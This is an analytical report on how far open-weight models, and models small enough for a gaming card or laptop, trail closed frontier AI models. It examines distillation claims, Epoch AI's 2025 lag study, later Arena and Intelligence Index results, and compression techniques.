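**Published methods.** Once one company shows that something is possible, others know what to try. Several developers built reasoning models within months of o1, although OpenAI hid the model's reasoning. In biology, academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months, knowing little more than the outline of its design. Their program scored about 80 on a measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* finds that the time open models take to catch up has halved with each new era of AI, and attributes this mainly to reverse-engineering, with distillation as a smaller factor.

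Researchers take know-how from one employer to the next, and Toner notes that a valuable trade secret may be only a sentence long. But researchers also move to the richest companies. Ho estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice what DeepSeek does, after adjusting for living costs. Staff moves therefore probably don't favour the companies that are behind.

Three people told The Information that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips despite US export rules. If they are right, American estimates may assume too little computing power and so understate what Chinese developers could do without distillation.

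Interconnects predicts that open models will stay close behind closed ones, especially in coding, because public code is plentiful and a program can check whether an answer works. Developers can therefore train on coding problems without a teacher model.

A developer could directly measure how much distillation contributes by training the same model twice, once with a closed model's outputs and once without. DeepSeek did something similar with the smaller models it distilled from R1, but only the accused developers have the data to do this when the teacher is a closed model. Outsiders have to rely on weaker evidence.

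ByteDance offers a partial comparison with companies accused of distillation. It reportedly banned its researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*), and Anthropic has not accused it of distillation. Ho guesses that ByteDance's Doubao Pro performs poorly for the computing power it used, as one would expect if distillation saves a lot of it. But Ho says the same of xAI's Grok 3 and 4, so other things can make a model inefficient.

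Private tests can show whether the gains from distillation are narrow. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Distillation aimed at particular skills could cause that, but so could ordinary tuning for public tests. Some people also compare the words that models overuse to infer whose outputs they were trained on. These comparisons suggest that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's, but similar ones have led people to suggest that Anthropic trained on DeepSeek's.

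### When the strongest models stay private

Withheld models provide another test of whether rivals depend on distillation, because a rival can't train on outputs it has never seen. Anthropic did not offer its Mythos models to the general public in 2026, and by September it had seen no attempts to distil them. Yet Fortune (2026) described Moonshot's Kimi K3 as a Mythos-level model that arrived months ahead of schedule, and in September Anthropic warned that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 rivalled Mythos at hacking. Researchers quoted in the South China Morning Post (Shen, 2026) pointed to the lack of evidence for distillation, and some credited Moonshot's own technical innovations.

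Closed models may still have been needed as teachers in these cases, because Anthropic also sold Fable, a public model with much of Mythos's ability and stronger safeguards. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to learn hacking skills from Fable, gave up because of those safeguards, and turned to the top model of another American company. Withholding one company's model may therefore have little effect while a competitor sells one nearly as good.

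In November 2026 Anthropic paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Ho had already said that withholding models would make it harder to keep up through distillation. Ho also expected companies that can run the best models for their own research to pull further ahead eventually. Anthropic said in a June letter that distillation was helping China reach the level of Mythos, which also implies that withholding models would lengthen the lag.

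People who think distillation matters less, including Toner and the researcher Braden Hancock, should expect a smaller effect. SiliconANGLE (2026) cited Hancock among those who doubt that distillation can explain Kimi K3. SemiAnalysis expects other developers to work out any company's advances eventually. Ho, Toner and Hancock gave their views months before the pause, so the expectations attributed to them here are inferred from those views.

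Delaying a model's release could also shorten the measured lag. Suppose a company finishes a model in January and releases it in July, and an open-weight model matches it the following January. The lag is six months counted from public release, but a year counted from when the model was finished. If the company never releases its model, the open-weight model becomes the first public one at that level, and the measured lag is zero.

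How soon a capability reaches home computers depends heavily on large open-weight models. Since January 2026 the best of them have trailed the closed frontier by four months on average, according to Epoch AI. Small models can be trained on an open-weight model's full reasoning, and even its probabilities, without any closed teacher. In a pause, developers would keep what they have already learned from the models on sale. They would be slowed mainly on abilities that no public model has yet, where they would have to rely on their own reinforcement learning and computing power.

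## Epoch AI's measurement for a single gaming card

Each comparison between a small model and ChatGPT, GPT-4 or o1 gives the lag for one capability. To get an average, Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI compared two years of frontier models with the best open-weight models that fit on one gaming card. On 15 August 2025 they reported that the open-weight models trailed the frontier by 6 to 12 months, depending on the measure. The newest card they considered, the RTX 5090, cost less than $2,500.

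Later results mostly fit a lag of that length, but they don't fit the rapid convergence that the study's trend lines imply for human votes.

### How the study worked

Epoch AI looked for the best models with up to 28 billion parameters for the RTX 4090 and up to 40 billion for the RTX 5090. Its own benchmark collection mostly covers frontier models, so it used the Open LLM Leaderboard, which tested a wide range of open models until it closed in February 2025. It checked and extended that list with data from Artificial Analysis.

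Epoch AI used four measures. It chose GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro because they test broad knowledge and reasoning, had plenty of published scores and were still hard enough to separate good models. It added the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index as a composite. To measure user preference, it used LMArena's "style-controlled" ratings, which adjust for features such as the length and formatting of an answer.

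For each small model, Epoch AI used Artificial Analysis' test result if there was one, otherwise its own, and the developer's figure only if it had neither. Developers' figures tend to be slightly higher. Epoch AI tested all the frontier models on GPQA Diamond itself, so on that exam the small models' scores and the frontier models' scores mostly came from different testers. The frontier score rose from 31% to 87% in 25 months, or a little over two points a month, so if one tester's scores ran two points higher than the other's, the lag would change by about a month.

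Epoch AI left out some potentially important small models because nobody had published scores for them. This can only lengthen the measured lag, by making small models look later than they were. Its published table of frontier models also lacks o1-preview, which scored 73% on GPQA Diamond three months before o1 came out. That omission shortens the lag because it makes the frontier look later.

Epoch AI fitted its two trend lines only to models that had the best score in their group when they came out. The lag is the average distance between the lines. To see how much a slope depended on particular models, Epoch AI refitted the line 500 times, each time to a random sample of the data points drawn with replacement, so some models appeared more than once and others not at all. The 90% confidence interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of those 500 slopes.

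These intervals apply to the slopes. The four average lags have no intervals, and "6 to 12 months" is the range across the measures, not a margin of error.

| Measure | Average lag | Best frontier score, August 2025 | Best card-sized score, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months | 69 (GPT-5) | 53 (Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507) |
| MMLU-Pro | 7.3 months | 87% (GPT-5 and others) | 82% (EXAONE 4.0 32B) |
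| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 months | 87% (Grok 4) | 74% (EXAONE 4.0 32B) |
| LMArena rating | 12.4 months | 1,461 (GPT-5) | 1,382 (Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507) |

### An average lag and an actual match

On MMLU-Pro, the average can be far from the dates on which small models caught up. Models of 14 or 15 billion parameters take about 8 GB at 4 bits, so they fit on a 24 GB card with room for long reasoning. Three of them matched a frontier score no later than any smaller or larger model within the size limits.

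The last column below comes from refitting the two lines to the record-setting models in Epoch AI's table. The refitted lines are 7.3 months apart on average over the frontier's whole range, from 49% to 87%, which matches Epoch AI's figure.

| Frontier model | Score | First match with 14 to 15 billion parameters | Actual lag | Distance between the lines at that score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 | 70% | Phi 4 (71%), December 2024 | 9 months | 7 months |
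| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 74% | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B (74%), January 2025 | 8 months | 6 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | 77% | Qwen3 14B (77%), April 2025 | 6 months | 6 months |
| o1, December 2024 | 84% | none by August 2025 | over 8 months | 4 months |

The lines give shorter lags because frontier scores rise in jumps. Claude 3 Opus scored 70% when the frontier line was at about 64%, and the line doesn't reach 70% until three months later. A line is a fair summary of the pace of progress, but it gives too late a date for when a particular capability arrived.

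The completed lags in the table fall from nine months to six, but they leave out o1, whose score was still unmatched after eight months, even by larger models that fit on a gaming card. The best of those larger models was LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B, at 82%. Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 85.2% in April 2026, so the lag for o1's score was at most 16 months. (Google's web page labels that row of scores as a multilingual test, but Google DeepMind's model card lists the smaller models' figures from the same row under MMLU-Pro.) Counting only completed matches tends to make recent lags look short, because the long ones haven't finished yet.

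Straight lines also fit percentage scores poorly near 100%. The refitted line for small models rises by 33 points a year and the frontier line by 22, and both reach 100% before the end of 2025. Epoch AI acknowledges that an S-shaped curve, which flattens towards 100%, suits such scores better. It got very similar lags with one, because most of the scores were in the middle of the range, where the two shapes hardly differ.

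The size limit also affects individual matches. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B scored 70% in September 2024, less than seven months after Claude 3 Opus, but its 33 billion parameters put it over the limit for the RTX 4090. Phi 4, which was within the limit, matched Claude 3 Opus three months later. A compressed Qwen2.5-32B barely fits on a 24 GB card with a short context, so someone who accepted those constraints would have had Claude 3 Opus's score sooner.

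### Why human votes give the longest lag

The average lag on LMArena is 12.4 months, five months longer than on either exam. The difference was larger for Microsoft's Phi 4. In December 2024 it scored 57.5% on GPQA Diamond, more than the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic had released less than six months earlier. But its LMArena rating was 1,258, below the 1,275 of the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Phi 4 was therefore about six months behind the frontier on GPQA Diamond and at least 18 months behind in LMArena's votes.

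One reason is probably what developers chose to train for. Phi 4 and the reasoning models that learned from DeepSeek-R1 gained most on hard science and maths questions, which LMArena's voters seldom ask. Google's Gemma 3 27B had the opposite profile to Phi 4, scoring only 43% on GPQA Diamond but 1,363 on LMArena, above GPT-4o.

The other reason is that exams hid much of the early gap. GPT-4 scored 31% on GPQA Diamond in 2023, only six points above guessing, so small models couldn't score far below it. Ratings have no such floor, and when Mistral 7B came out in autumn 2023, voters put it 162 points below GPT-4, which means they would have preferred GPT-4's answer about 72% of the time.

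If this is right, the extra lag in votes should be largest for the early models and then shrink, which roughly matches the dates in Epoch AI's table.

| Frontier model | Rating | First card-sized model to pass it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 1,275 | Gemma 2 27B, June 2024 | 12 months |
| GPT-4 Preview, November 2023 | 1,314 | QwQ-32B, March 2025 | 16 months |
| Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 | 1,322 | QwQ-32B, March 2025 | 12 months |
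| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 1,343 | Gemma 3 27B, March 2025 | 10 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | 1,367 | Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507, July 2025 | 9 months |
| o1, December 2024 | 1,398 | none by August 2025 | over 8 months |

By the summer of 2025, the best models that fit on a single gaming card were, on all four measures, at about the level the frontier had reached between September and December 2024. The 12.4-month lag is an average over a period in which small models improved a great deal, and the newest of them probably lagged by less.

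### Whether the two lines will meet

Epoch AI found that LMArena ratings were rising by 125 points a year for models that fit on a single gaming card and by 80 for frontier models. At the frontier's rate, a 12.4-month lag is a gap of about 83 points. If both trends continued, the smaller models would narrow that gap by 45 points a year and close it in about 22 months, around the middle of 2027. Epoch AI itself said only that the slopes suggest faster progress for models that people can run at home.

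Straight-line forecasts like this are easy to check 15 months later. The actual gap between GPT-5 and Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507 in August 2025 was 79 points. On the extended lines, it would have shrunk to about 50 points by the start of April 2026 and about 20 by late November.

In April 2026 the forecast looked accurate. On 2 April, when Claude Opus 4.6 was already on sale, Google reported an LMArena rating of 1,452 for Gemma 4 31B. LMArena is now called Arena, and Arena (2026) now rates Claude Opus 4.6 at 1,503, a gap of about 51 points.

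By 22 November the gap had probably widened again. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527, 75 points above Gemma 4 31B's April rating. Alibaba's newer Qwen3.8-27B, which joined the text ranking on 21 August according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, may have done better than Gemma. But each of the 15 highest-rated models, all at 1,493 or above, is either too large for a gaming card or available only through its developer. The gap was therefore at least 34 points, and at most 75 if Gemma 4 31B has kept its rating.

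Both groups fell below their trend lines. The frontier gained 66 points in 15 months, around 50 a year instead of 80. The trend line for small models would have reached about 1,547 by late November, higher than any model's score on the leaderboard, but no model that fits on a single card had reached 1,493. The 45-point difference in slopes came from a period when small models were catching up from a very low start and developers were learning to make them reason, and neither of those gains can be repeated.

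Arena changed its method between the two dates, which could affect the comparison. Since 12 May 2026 it has also counted votes from ordinary one-model chats, which it converts into contests between two models. These chats tend to have longer and harder prompts, with more coding, which might lower small models' ratings. The effect on individual ratings seems to have been small. In September 2026, Arena still rated Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507 at 1,382, while Mistral Small 3 had gone from 1,275 to 1,274 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B from 1,330 to 1,317.

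The study's data also has a small inconsistency. Arena lists the 1,382 rating under the version of Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507 that answers without long reasoning, while Epoch AI's exam scores for the model are labelled as the reasoning version's. A home user would have to switch between the two versions to get both results.

The lag in months has held up better than the forecast of convergence. On the November board, Gemma 4 31B ranks 84th, ahead of every frontier model in Epoch AI's table, including Claude Opus 4.1 (86th), Gemini 2.5 Pro (95th) and GPT-5 (113th). It came out 12 months after Gemini 2.5 Pro and eight months after the other two. Some of these models are only a few places apart, and ranks that close can easily change, but a lag of 8 to 12 months is consistent with the votes from early 2025.

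### Objections to the figures

**Small models may be tuned to the tests.** Epoch AI warned of this but did not estimate how much it lengthens the lag. Tuning can happen without cheating if a developer fails to remove test questions from the training data, trains on very similar problems, or keeps whichever version of the model scores best. Small models are especially prone to this because a high score for their size is often their main selling point.

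Some GPQA Diamond scores in Epoch AI's table may overstate how capable small models are. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen3 14B each scored 60% on GPQA Diamond and 77% on MMLU-Pro. Tencent's Hunyuan-7B and Xiaomi's MiMo, which has 7.8 billion parameters, also scored about 60% on GPQA Diamond, level with the frontier of nine months before, but only 58% and 59% on MMLU-Pro. Their size doesn't explain the gap, because DeepSeek's distilled 8-billion-parameter model scored 61% on GPQA Diamond and 74% on MMLU-Pro. Either the two models were good at a narrow kind of question, or their GPQA scores were too high.

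*How far behind are open models* helps estimate the size of the effect. It measures the time between the first closed model passing a given benchmark score and the first open-weight model of any size doing so, across 17 benchmarks. The gap was 4 to 6 months on the nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on the eight private ones, whose questions developers can't train on directly. If the same ratio held for models that fit on a single gaming card, Epoch AI's lags of 6 to 7 months on tests would become 11 to 13 months, close to the 12.4 months it got from votes.

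That agreement may be partly luck. The private benchmarks also cover different subjects from the public ones, and two of them probably exaggerate the gap. OpenAI had special access to one, FrontierMath, and closed models may have seen some questions from the other, ARC-AGI. Faults at the companies that host open models for testing could also lower those models' scores. On the other hand, the post speculates that the gap is even wider in real work, because developers of every kind train on tasks with answers a program can check. Developers can also train a model to write the kind of answer that voters like. A year is a better guess than six months for how long a card owner waits for general ability, but the evidence for it is indirect.

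Epoch AI acknowledges that a context of 8,000 tokens is short for a reasoning model, though it adds that software can shrink the cache. At 20,000 tokens, the largest model that fits on a 32 GB card falls to about 25 billion parameters.

The stricter limit would remove QwQ-32B, EXAONE 4.0 32B and both of Alibaba's Qwen3 models with about 30 billion parameters from the table. The first model that fits on the card and matches o1-mini on the Intelligence Index would then be Qwen3 14B, in April 2025, instead of QwQ-32B in March, and the lag would be seven and a half months instead of just under six. The effect is larger for o1's score of 52, which Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507 passed in July 2025, because no model in the table passed it under the stricter limit. These are upper estimates of the effect, because Epoch AI's cache figure is high for current designs.

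**The size rule excludes larger models that an owner could still run slowly.** Epoch AI expects that allowing them would shorten the lag only modestly, though it acknowledges that the rule is biased against mixture-of-experts models. Smaller mixture-of-experts models still did well, including Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507, which had the best index score and rating of any card-sized model in the study.

Results from 2026 suggest that larger mixture-of-experts models, which generate text slowly on a single gaming card, would have added little. Google's comparison from April rates Alibaba's 122-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, at 1,416, the 27-billion-parameter model from the same family at 1,404, and Gemma 4 31B above both. Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) likewise found that Qwen3.5 27B matched the larger model on the Intelligence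 Index at about a fifth of the size.

**Three of the four measures overlap.** Epoch AI notes that the version of the Intelligence Index it used included both GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, so the three lags of 6 to 7 months don't confirm one another as strongly as three independent tests would. The votes are the only separate source, and they gave nearly twice the lag. A newer version of the index might be a more independent check. Version 4.0 dropped MMLU-Pro, according to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*, and version 5.0.2, current in late 2026, includes neither exam.

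### Results since the study

Epoch AI had not repeated the gaming-card measurement by late November 2026. The later studies in *Open-weight models*, its running list of work on the subject, cover open-weight models of any size, and most of the leading models are far too large for a gaming card.

Results that Artificial Analysis published in April 2026 partly update Epoch AI's measurement. Qwen3.5 27B scored 42 on the Intelligence Index, the same as GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting, and Gemma 4 31B scored 39, the same as GPT-5 at its low setting. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so the lag was eight months or less. That is close to Epoch AI's average for the index, but the small models matched GPT-5 only at these lower settings, and it scores higher when it reasons for longer. Both small models also did much worse than GPT-5 on a test of factual knowledge.

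On GPQA Diamond, Qwen3.5 27B scored 86% in Artificial Analysis' tests, and Google reported 84.3% for Gemma 4 31B. In Epoch AI's table, Gemini 2.5 Pro first reached 84% in March 2025. The lag to that score was therefore about a year at most, and may have been somewhat less, since Qwen3.5 27B was already out when Gemma 4 appeared. The lag on this exam averaged 7.4 months in 2025, but it may have been closer to a year for the highest scores in that year's table.

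Extending the index series is difficult. In August 2026, Willison (2026) noted in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* that the model tied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and was one point behind two open-weight models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters. By late 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* gave the same model a score of 20, because the index had moved to harder tests. Working out when the frontier first reached that level would require finding the earliest frontier model that scores 20 on the new version, but Artificial Analysis only estimates the new scores of some older models.

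In December 2025, Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* restated the finding more strongly, putting the lag at "only a year or less". It concluded that companies would struggle to keep a commercial lead with any fixed level of ability, and would have to keep improving their models or compete on other services. For regulators, it concluded that frontier capabilities were "likely to be widely available and unrestricted in less than a year".

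The data support the commercial conclusion, which needs only a rough estimate of the lag, but the regulatory conclusion is less secure. Epoch AI's figure for chat votes was slightly over a year, and correcting for models tuned to the tests would put the lag on exams at about a year too. Epoch AI also wrote that models for personal computers are accessible to billions of people, but its measurement assumes a top gaming card, which few people own. A regulator worried about a few skilled people misusing a model can ignore that, because anyone determined can buy a card. A bigger concern for that regulator would be whether exam questions and chat votes are a good guide to dangerous tasks, which often involve hours of work with software tools.

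## The best open-weight models and the ones that fit on one machine

A capability usually reaches home computers in two steps. First, a developer publishes an open-weight model that matches a closed one but needs a server. Later, a model that fits on one machine matches the large open one. Epoch AI's gaming-card study measured the two steps together. The timing of the first step depends on how quickly companies such as Moonshot and DeepSeek can copy or rediscover what the developers of closed models did, and the timing of the second depends on how much ability a developer can fit into the memory of a gaming card or a laptop.

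### From closed models to open weights

Epoch AI has made three estimates of how far open-weight models of any size trail closed ones. Its 2024 report estimated a lag of 5 to 22 months, depending on the benchmark. In October 2025 it estimated an average lag of three months, or about 7 points on its Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it estimated that the lag since January had averaged four months, or 8 points.

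The rise from three months to four is too small to mean much. Epoch AI gives Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 a score of 151.6, with an uncertainty interval from 148.4 to 159.3, which is wider than the 8-point gap. The average also looks short compared with Epoch AI's own table. Gemini 3 Pro passed Kimi K2.6's score five months before Kimi K2.6 came out, and GPT-5 passed Kimi K2.5's score more than five and a half months before that model did. OpenAI took eight and a half months to gain 8 points, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. The average may be short because Epoch AI counts scores that fall slightly below a frontier model's as matches.

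Other estimates are similar. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, estimated a lag of 4.4 months from data on the length of tasks models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US offerings*. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its technology chief has described its report as partly advocacy. In Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a speaker from Artificial Analysis said the lag had been roughly three to nine months since mid-2023.

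The newest figures come from Raschka's post *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (3 December 2026). For each major open-weight release, Raschka measured the time from the first day a closed model on public sale reached the same score to the day the weights became public. This is the lag as this report defines it, without the hardware limit.

Raschka used the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis because the better-known Intelligence Index changes its tests between versions. The Progress Index uses item response theory, according to Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends*. Exam boards use this method to compare pupils who sat different papers. It estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together, so models given different tests can be scored on one scale.

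| Open-weight model | Weights public | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November 2026 | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 1 December 2026 | 175 days |

These lags show no steady trend. R1 came out 130 days after o1-preview, and Llama came out 71 days after GPT-4o. Ergo's lag is long because it was the best American open-weight model but not the best open-weight model overall. It scored 323, and Kimi K3.1 Pro had already scored 337.

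Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which was 64 days old when Moonshot published the weights. By 3 December, when Raschka wrote, the lag had grown to 93 days. For someone who relies on open weights, the lag grows by a day every day until the next good release, so it is shortest at release. By then the closed frontier had moved to Claude Fable 5.2, with a score of 368.

### Why the choice of tests matters so much

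SemiAnalysis considers it a mistake to measure several years of models with one set of tests. Developers write a benchmark to distinguish current models, and companies then train for it until the best models score near the top. Everyone then moves to a harder one. SemiAnalysis split the history into three periods, chose tests for each, and measured how long an open-weight model took to match the closed model that began the period.

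| Period | Typical tests | Closed model | Open-weight model that caught up | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | School maths, short programs, general knowledge | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | about 17 months, counted from March 2023 |
| Reasoning | Competition maths, expert-level questions | o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 8.5 months |
| Agents | Software projects, web research, customer service | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months |

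The time halves in each period, but that pattern rests on three cases and on which model is chosen to start each period. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Claude Opus 4.5 on SemiAnalysis' own agent tests, and an open-weight model took six months to pass GPT-5.2, which is more than half of the previous period's 8.5 months. In the first period, Mixtral matched GPT-3.5 in LMSYS's blind votes seven months before Llama 3.1 405B came out.

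Matching the model that opened a period is also easier than matching the frontier. In the agent period, OpenAI and Anthropic together released a model every 51 days on average, so about three models newer than Opus 4.5 came out in the time Kimi K2.6 took to reach its level.

Estimates of how far a model trails the frontier can differ by months depending on the test. Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis' agent tests about five weeks after Fable 5 came out, but it trailed the closed frontier by 95 days on Raschka's scale. SemiAnalysis' staff still prefer Fable for daily work, which they attribute to Anthropic's better software around the model. They also admit that developers can easily train for public tests.

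A single modern test is also unreliable for old models. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applied version 4.1 of the Intelligence Index to every model since 2023. The lag of open models peaked at 9.8 months in December 2024, when DeepSeek V3 only matched Claude 3 Opus, and fell to 2.2 months with DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. On SemiAnalysis' tests from the earlier period, DeepSeek V3 was about level with GPT-4o, a lag of seven months. Models from 2023 score so low on the new tests that their order is mostly noise. yaroslavvb removed Solar Mini because it ranked above Mixtral and Llama 2 70B, which were clearly stronger.

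### A forecast of parity for 3 December 2026

A chart circulating in June 2026 showed the lag of open-weight models on the Intelligence Index shrinking steadily from the summer of 2024. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin (2026), a founder of the AI company Doubleword, extended the line until it reached zero, which gave the date in the title, but did not believe the projection.

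Artificial Analysis also publishes results for 18 separate benchmarks, and Dborin repeated the calculation for each. The average lag across all 18 stayed just under five months throughout the period. The lag in coding fell from 15 months to one or two, while the lag on most of the other tests grew moderately. Progress in coding accounts for much of the improvement in the headline index.

Raschka published on the day the trend line had predicted parity, and put the best open-weight model 93 days behind. The flat average was more accurate than the line, though it overestimated the gap if Raschka's measure is right. Raschka's measure and Dborin's average aren't quite comparable, because Dborin's gives every test the same weight, so a physics test on which open models do badly counts as much as a coding test.

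Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) reports that the best open-weight models scored 54 on the Intelligence Index at the end of April, against 60 for GPT-5.5. A year earlier, the corresponding scores were 22 and 35. The gap was wider on some harder tasks. The three leading open models solved 4 to 12% of research-level physics problems, against 27% for GPT-5.5, and 43 to 46% of hard command-line tasks, against 61%.

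### Two years on the same laptop

None of these leading models fits on a home computer. Kimi K2.6 has a trillion parameters, DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. Quantized to 4 bits, Kimi K2.6 would take about 540 GB, more than four times the maximum memory of a MacBook Pro.

*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* tracked the best model such a MacBook could run. To qualify, a model had to be released by the given date, fit in 128 GB at a usable level of compression, and generate at least 5 tokens a second. All scores are on version 4.0 of the Intelligence Index.

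| Date | Best model on a 128 GB MacBook Pro, according to the post | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 10 |
| October 2024 | Qwen 2.5 72B | 72 billion | 16 |
| March 2025 | Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | 14 |
| October 2025 | gpt-oss-120B | 117 billion | 33 |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 billion | 47 |

The March 2025 entry doesn't follow the post's rule, since Qwen 2.5 72B was still available and scored 16. With that corrected, the score didn't change for several months and then tripled in a little over a year. Apple's chips got about 50% faster at reading memory over the two years, which lets models run faster but doesn't change which ones fit.

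The post credits three changes in the models, starting with mixture of experts, which overcame the limit on speed. Dense models much larger than 70 billion parameters would have been too slow on the laptop, but gpt-oss-120B, which uses mixture of experts, was several times faster. OpenAI also released it in a 4-bit format, so people at home run the same weights that the testers scored.

But part of gpt-oss-120B's jump must have come from reasoning, since the Llama and Qwen models before it answered without long intermediate steps. In Artificial Analysis's tests of two small models from 2026, Qwen3.5 27B scored 42 with reasoning and 37 without, and Gemma 4 31B scored 39 with reasoning and 32 without.

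Heavier compression then let DeepSeek V4 Flash fit on one machine. At the usual 4 bits per parameter, its weights would need about 153 GB. In the 80.8 GB copy, antirez stored the ordinary experts at about 2 bits and kept the attention layers, the output layer and the experts that every token uses at 8 bits, for an average of 2.3 bits per parameter. This makes sense because each ordinary expert handles only some of the tokens, so its rounding errors do limited damage, whereas an error in the attention layers affects every token.

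The last change was better training of small reasoning models. Qwen3.6 27B, released two days before DeepSeek V4 Flash, scored 46 and needs only 15 GB at 4 bits. The one-point difference between the two models may disappear on a laptop because, according to the post, the 2-bit mix will probably lose slightly more quality than a 4-bit copy.

By August the laptop's extra memory probably made little difference on this index. Qwen3.8-27B, which fits on a 24 GB gaming card, scored one point below DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to Willison, and V4 Pro is far too large for the laptop. The laptop can hold some compressed copies of V4 Flash, which DeepSeek updated at the end of July. The copies in Atomic Chat's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731-GGUF* start at 70 GB. But V4 Flash is the smaller of DeepSeek's two models and is unlikely to have scored much above Qwen3.8-27B.

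The post also calculates that laptop intelligence doubled every 10.7 months, more than twice as fast as transistor counts double under Moore's law. That comparison isn't meaningful, because doubling a score on this index doesn't mean doubling anything else. A different choice of tests would also have given a different rate of doubling. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.6 27B vs Claude Sonnet 4.6* shows that Qwen3.6 27B dropped from 46 to 38 on a later version of the index, though the model had not changed.

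### The full lag for two 27-billion-parameter models

For the same reason, a lag is only valid if both scores come from the same version of the index. Enough scores are public to estimate the lag for Qwen3.6 27B and Qwen3.8-27B, which both fit on a 24 GB card when quantized to 4 bits.

Alibaba released Qwen3.6 27B on 22 April 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.6 27B*. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked in a three-way tie* reports that when version 4.0 of the index came out, GPT-5.2 led with 50, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 49 and Gemini 3 Pro with 48. Google released Gemini 3 Pro, the oldest of the three, on 18 November 2025, so Qwen3.6 27B lagged it by at least five months. The lag behind the frontier could be longer if an earlier model had also reached Qwen3.6 27B's score of 46. GPT-5 scored 42 at its medium setting,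 and if its high setting reached 46, the lag was eight and a half months.

Qwen3.8-27B followed on 14 August and scored 52 on version 4.1.1, according to Artificial Analysis. Artificial Analysis (2026) had introduced that version eight days earlier, changing most scores by less than a point from version 4.1. On version 4.1, yaroslavvb found that GPT-5.4, released on 5 March, was the first closed model to match the open-weight GLM-5.2. In August, Willison listed GLM-5.2 one point above Qwen3.8-27B. GPT-5.4 was therefore probably also the first closed model to reach Qwen3.8-27B's level, which makes the lag a little over five months. The lag is very unlikely to have been less than about four months, because GPT-5.5, released on 23 April, scored three points higher than GPT-5.4 on version 4.0.

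| | Qwen3.6 27B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 46 (version 4.0) | 52 (version 4.1.1) |
| First closed model at that level | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025, or earlier | probably GPT-5.4, March 2026 |
| Large open-weight model at that level | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 |
| Closed model to large open model | at least 2.3 months | 3.4 months |
| Large open model to gaming card | 2.8 months | 2 months |
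| Whole lag | 5 to 8.5 months | about 5 months |

In both cases, it took only two or three months for the capability to go from needing a server to running on a gaming card. These totals are close to the 6.3 months that Epoch AI found in 2025 using an older version of the index, and they have the same weakness, because much of the index consisted of public tests.

The small model also loses more points than the large one on harder tests. Between versions 4.0 and 4.1, GPT-5.4 fell by at most 6 points from 57, while Qwen3.6 27B fell by 8. The version current in late 2026 has longer tasks and mostly private questions, so a lag measured on it might well be longer.

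The index also doesn't measure waiting time. Qwen3.8-27B averaged 28.8 minutes per task on Artificial Analysis' newest tasks, running at 64 tokens a second on a hosted server. At the 15 to 30 tokens a second that Willison got on a laptop, the same output would take one to two hours.

The gap also keeps growing after release, as it does for the large open models. If Qwen3.8-27B was still the best model for a gaming card on 3 December, the closed frontier had reached its level almost nine months earlier.

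### Running larger models from ordinary memory

A computer's main memory is cheaper per gigabyte than a graphics card's, and software can split a model between the two. But a typical desktop reads main memory at about 90 GB/s, less than a tenth of the rate at which an RTX 4090 reads its own. A dense 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, stored entirely in main memory, could generate only about two tokens a second.

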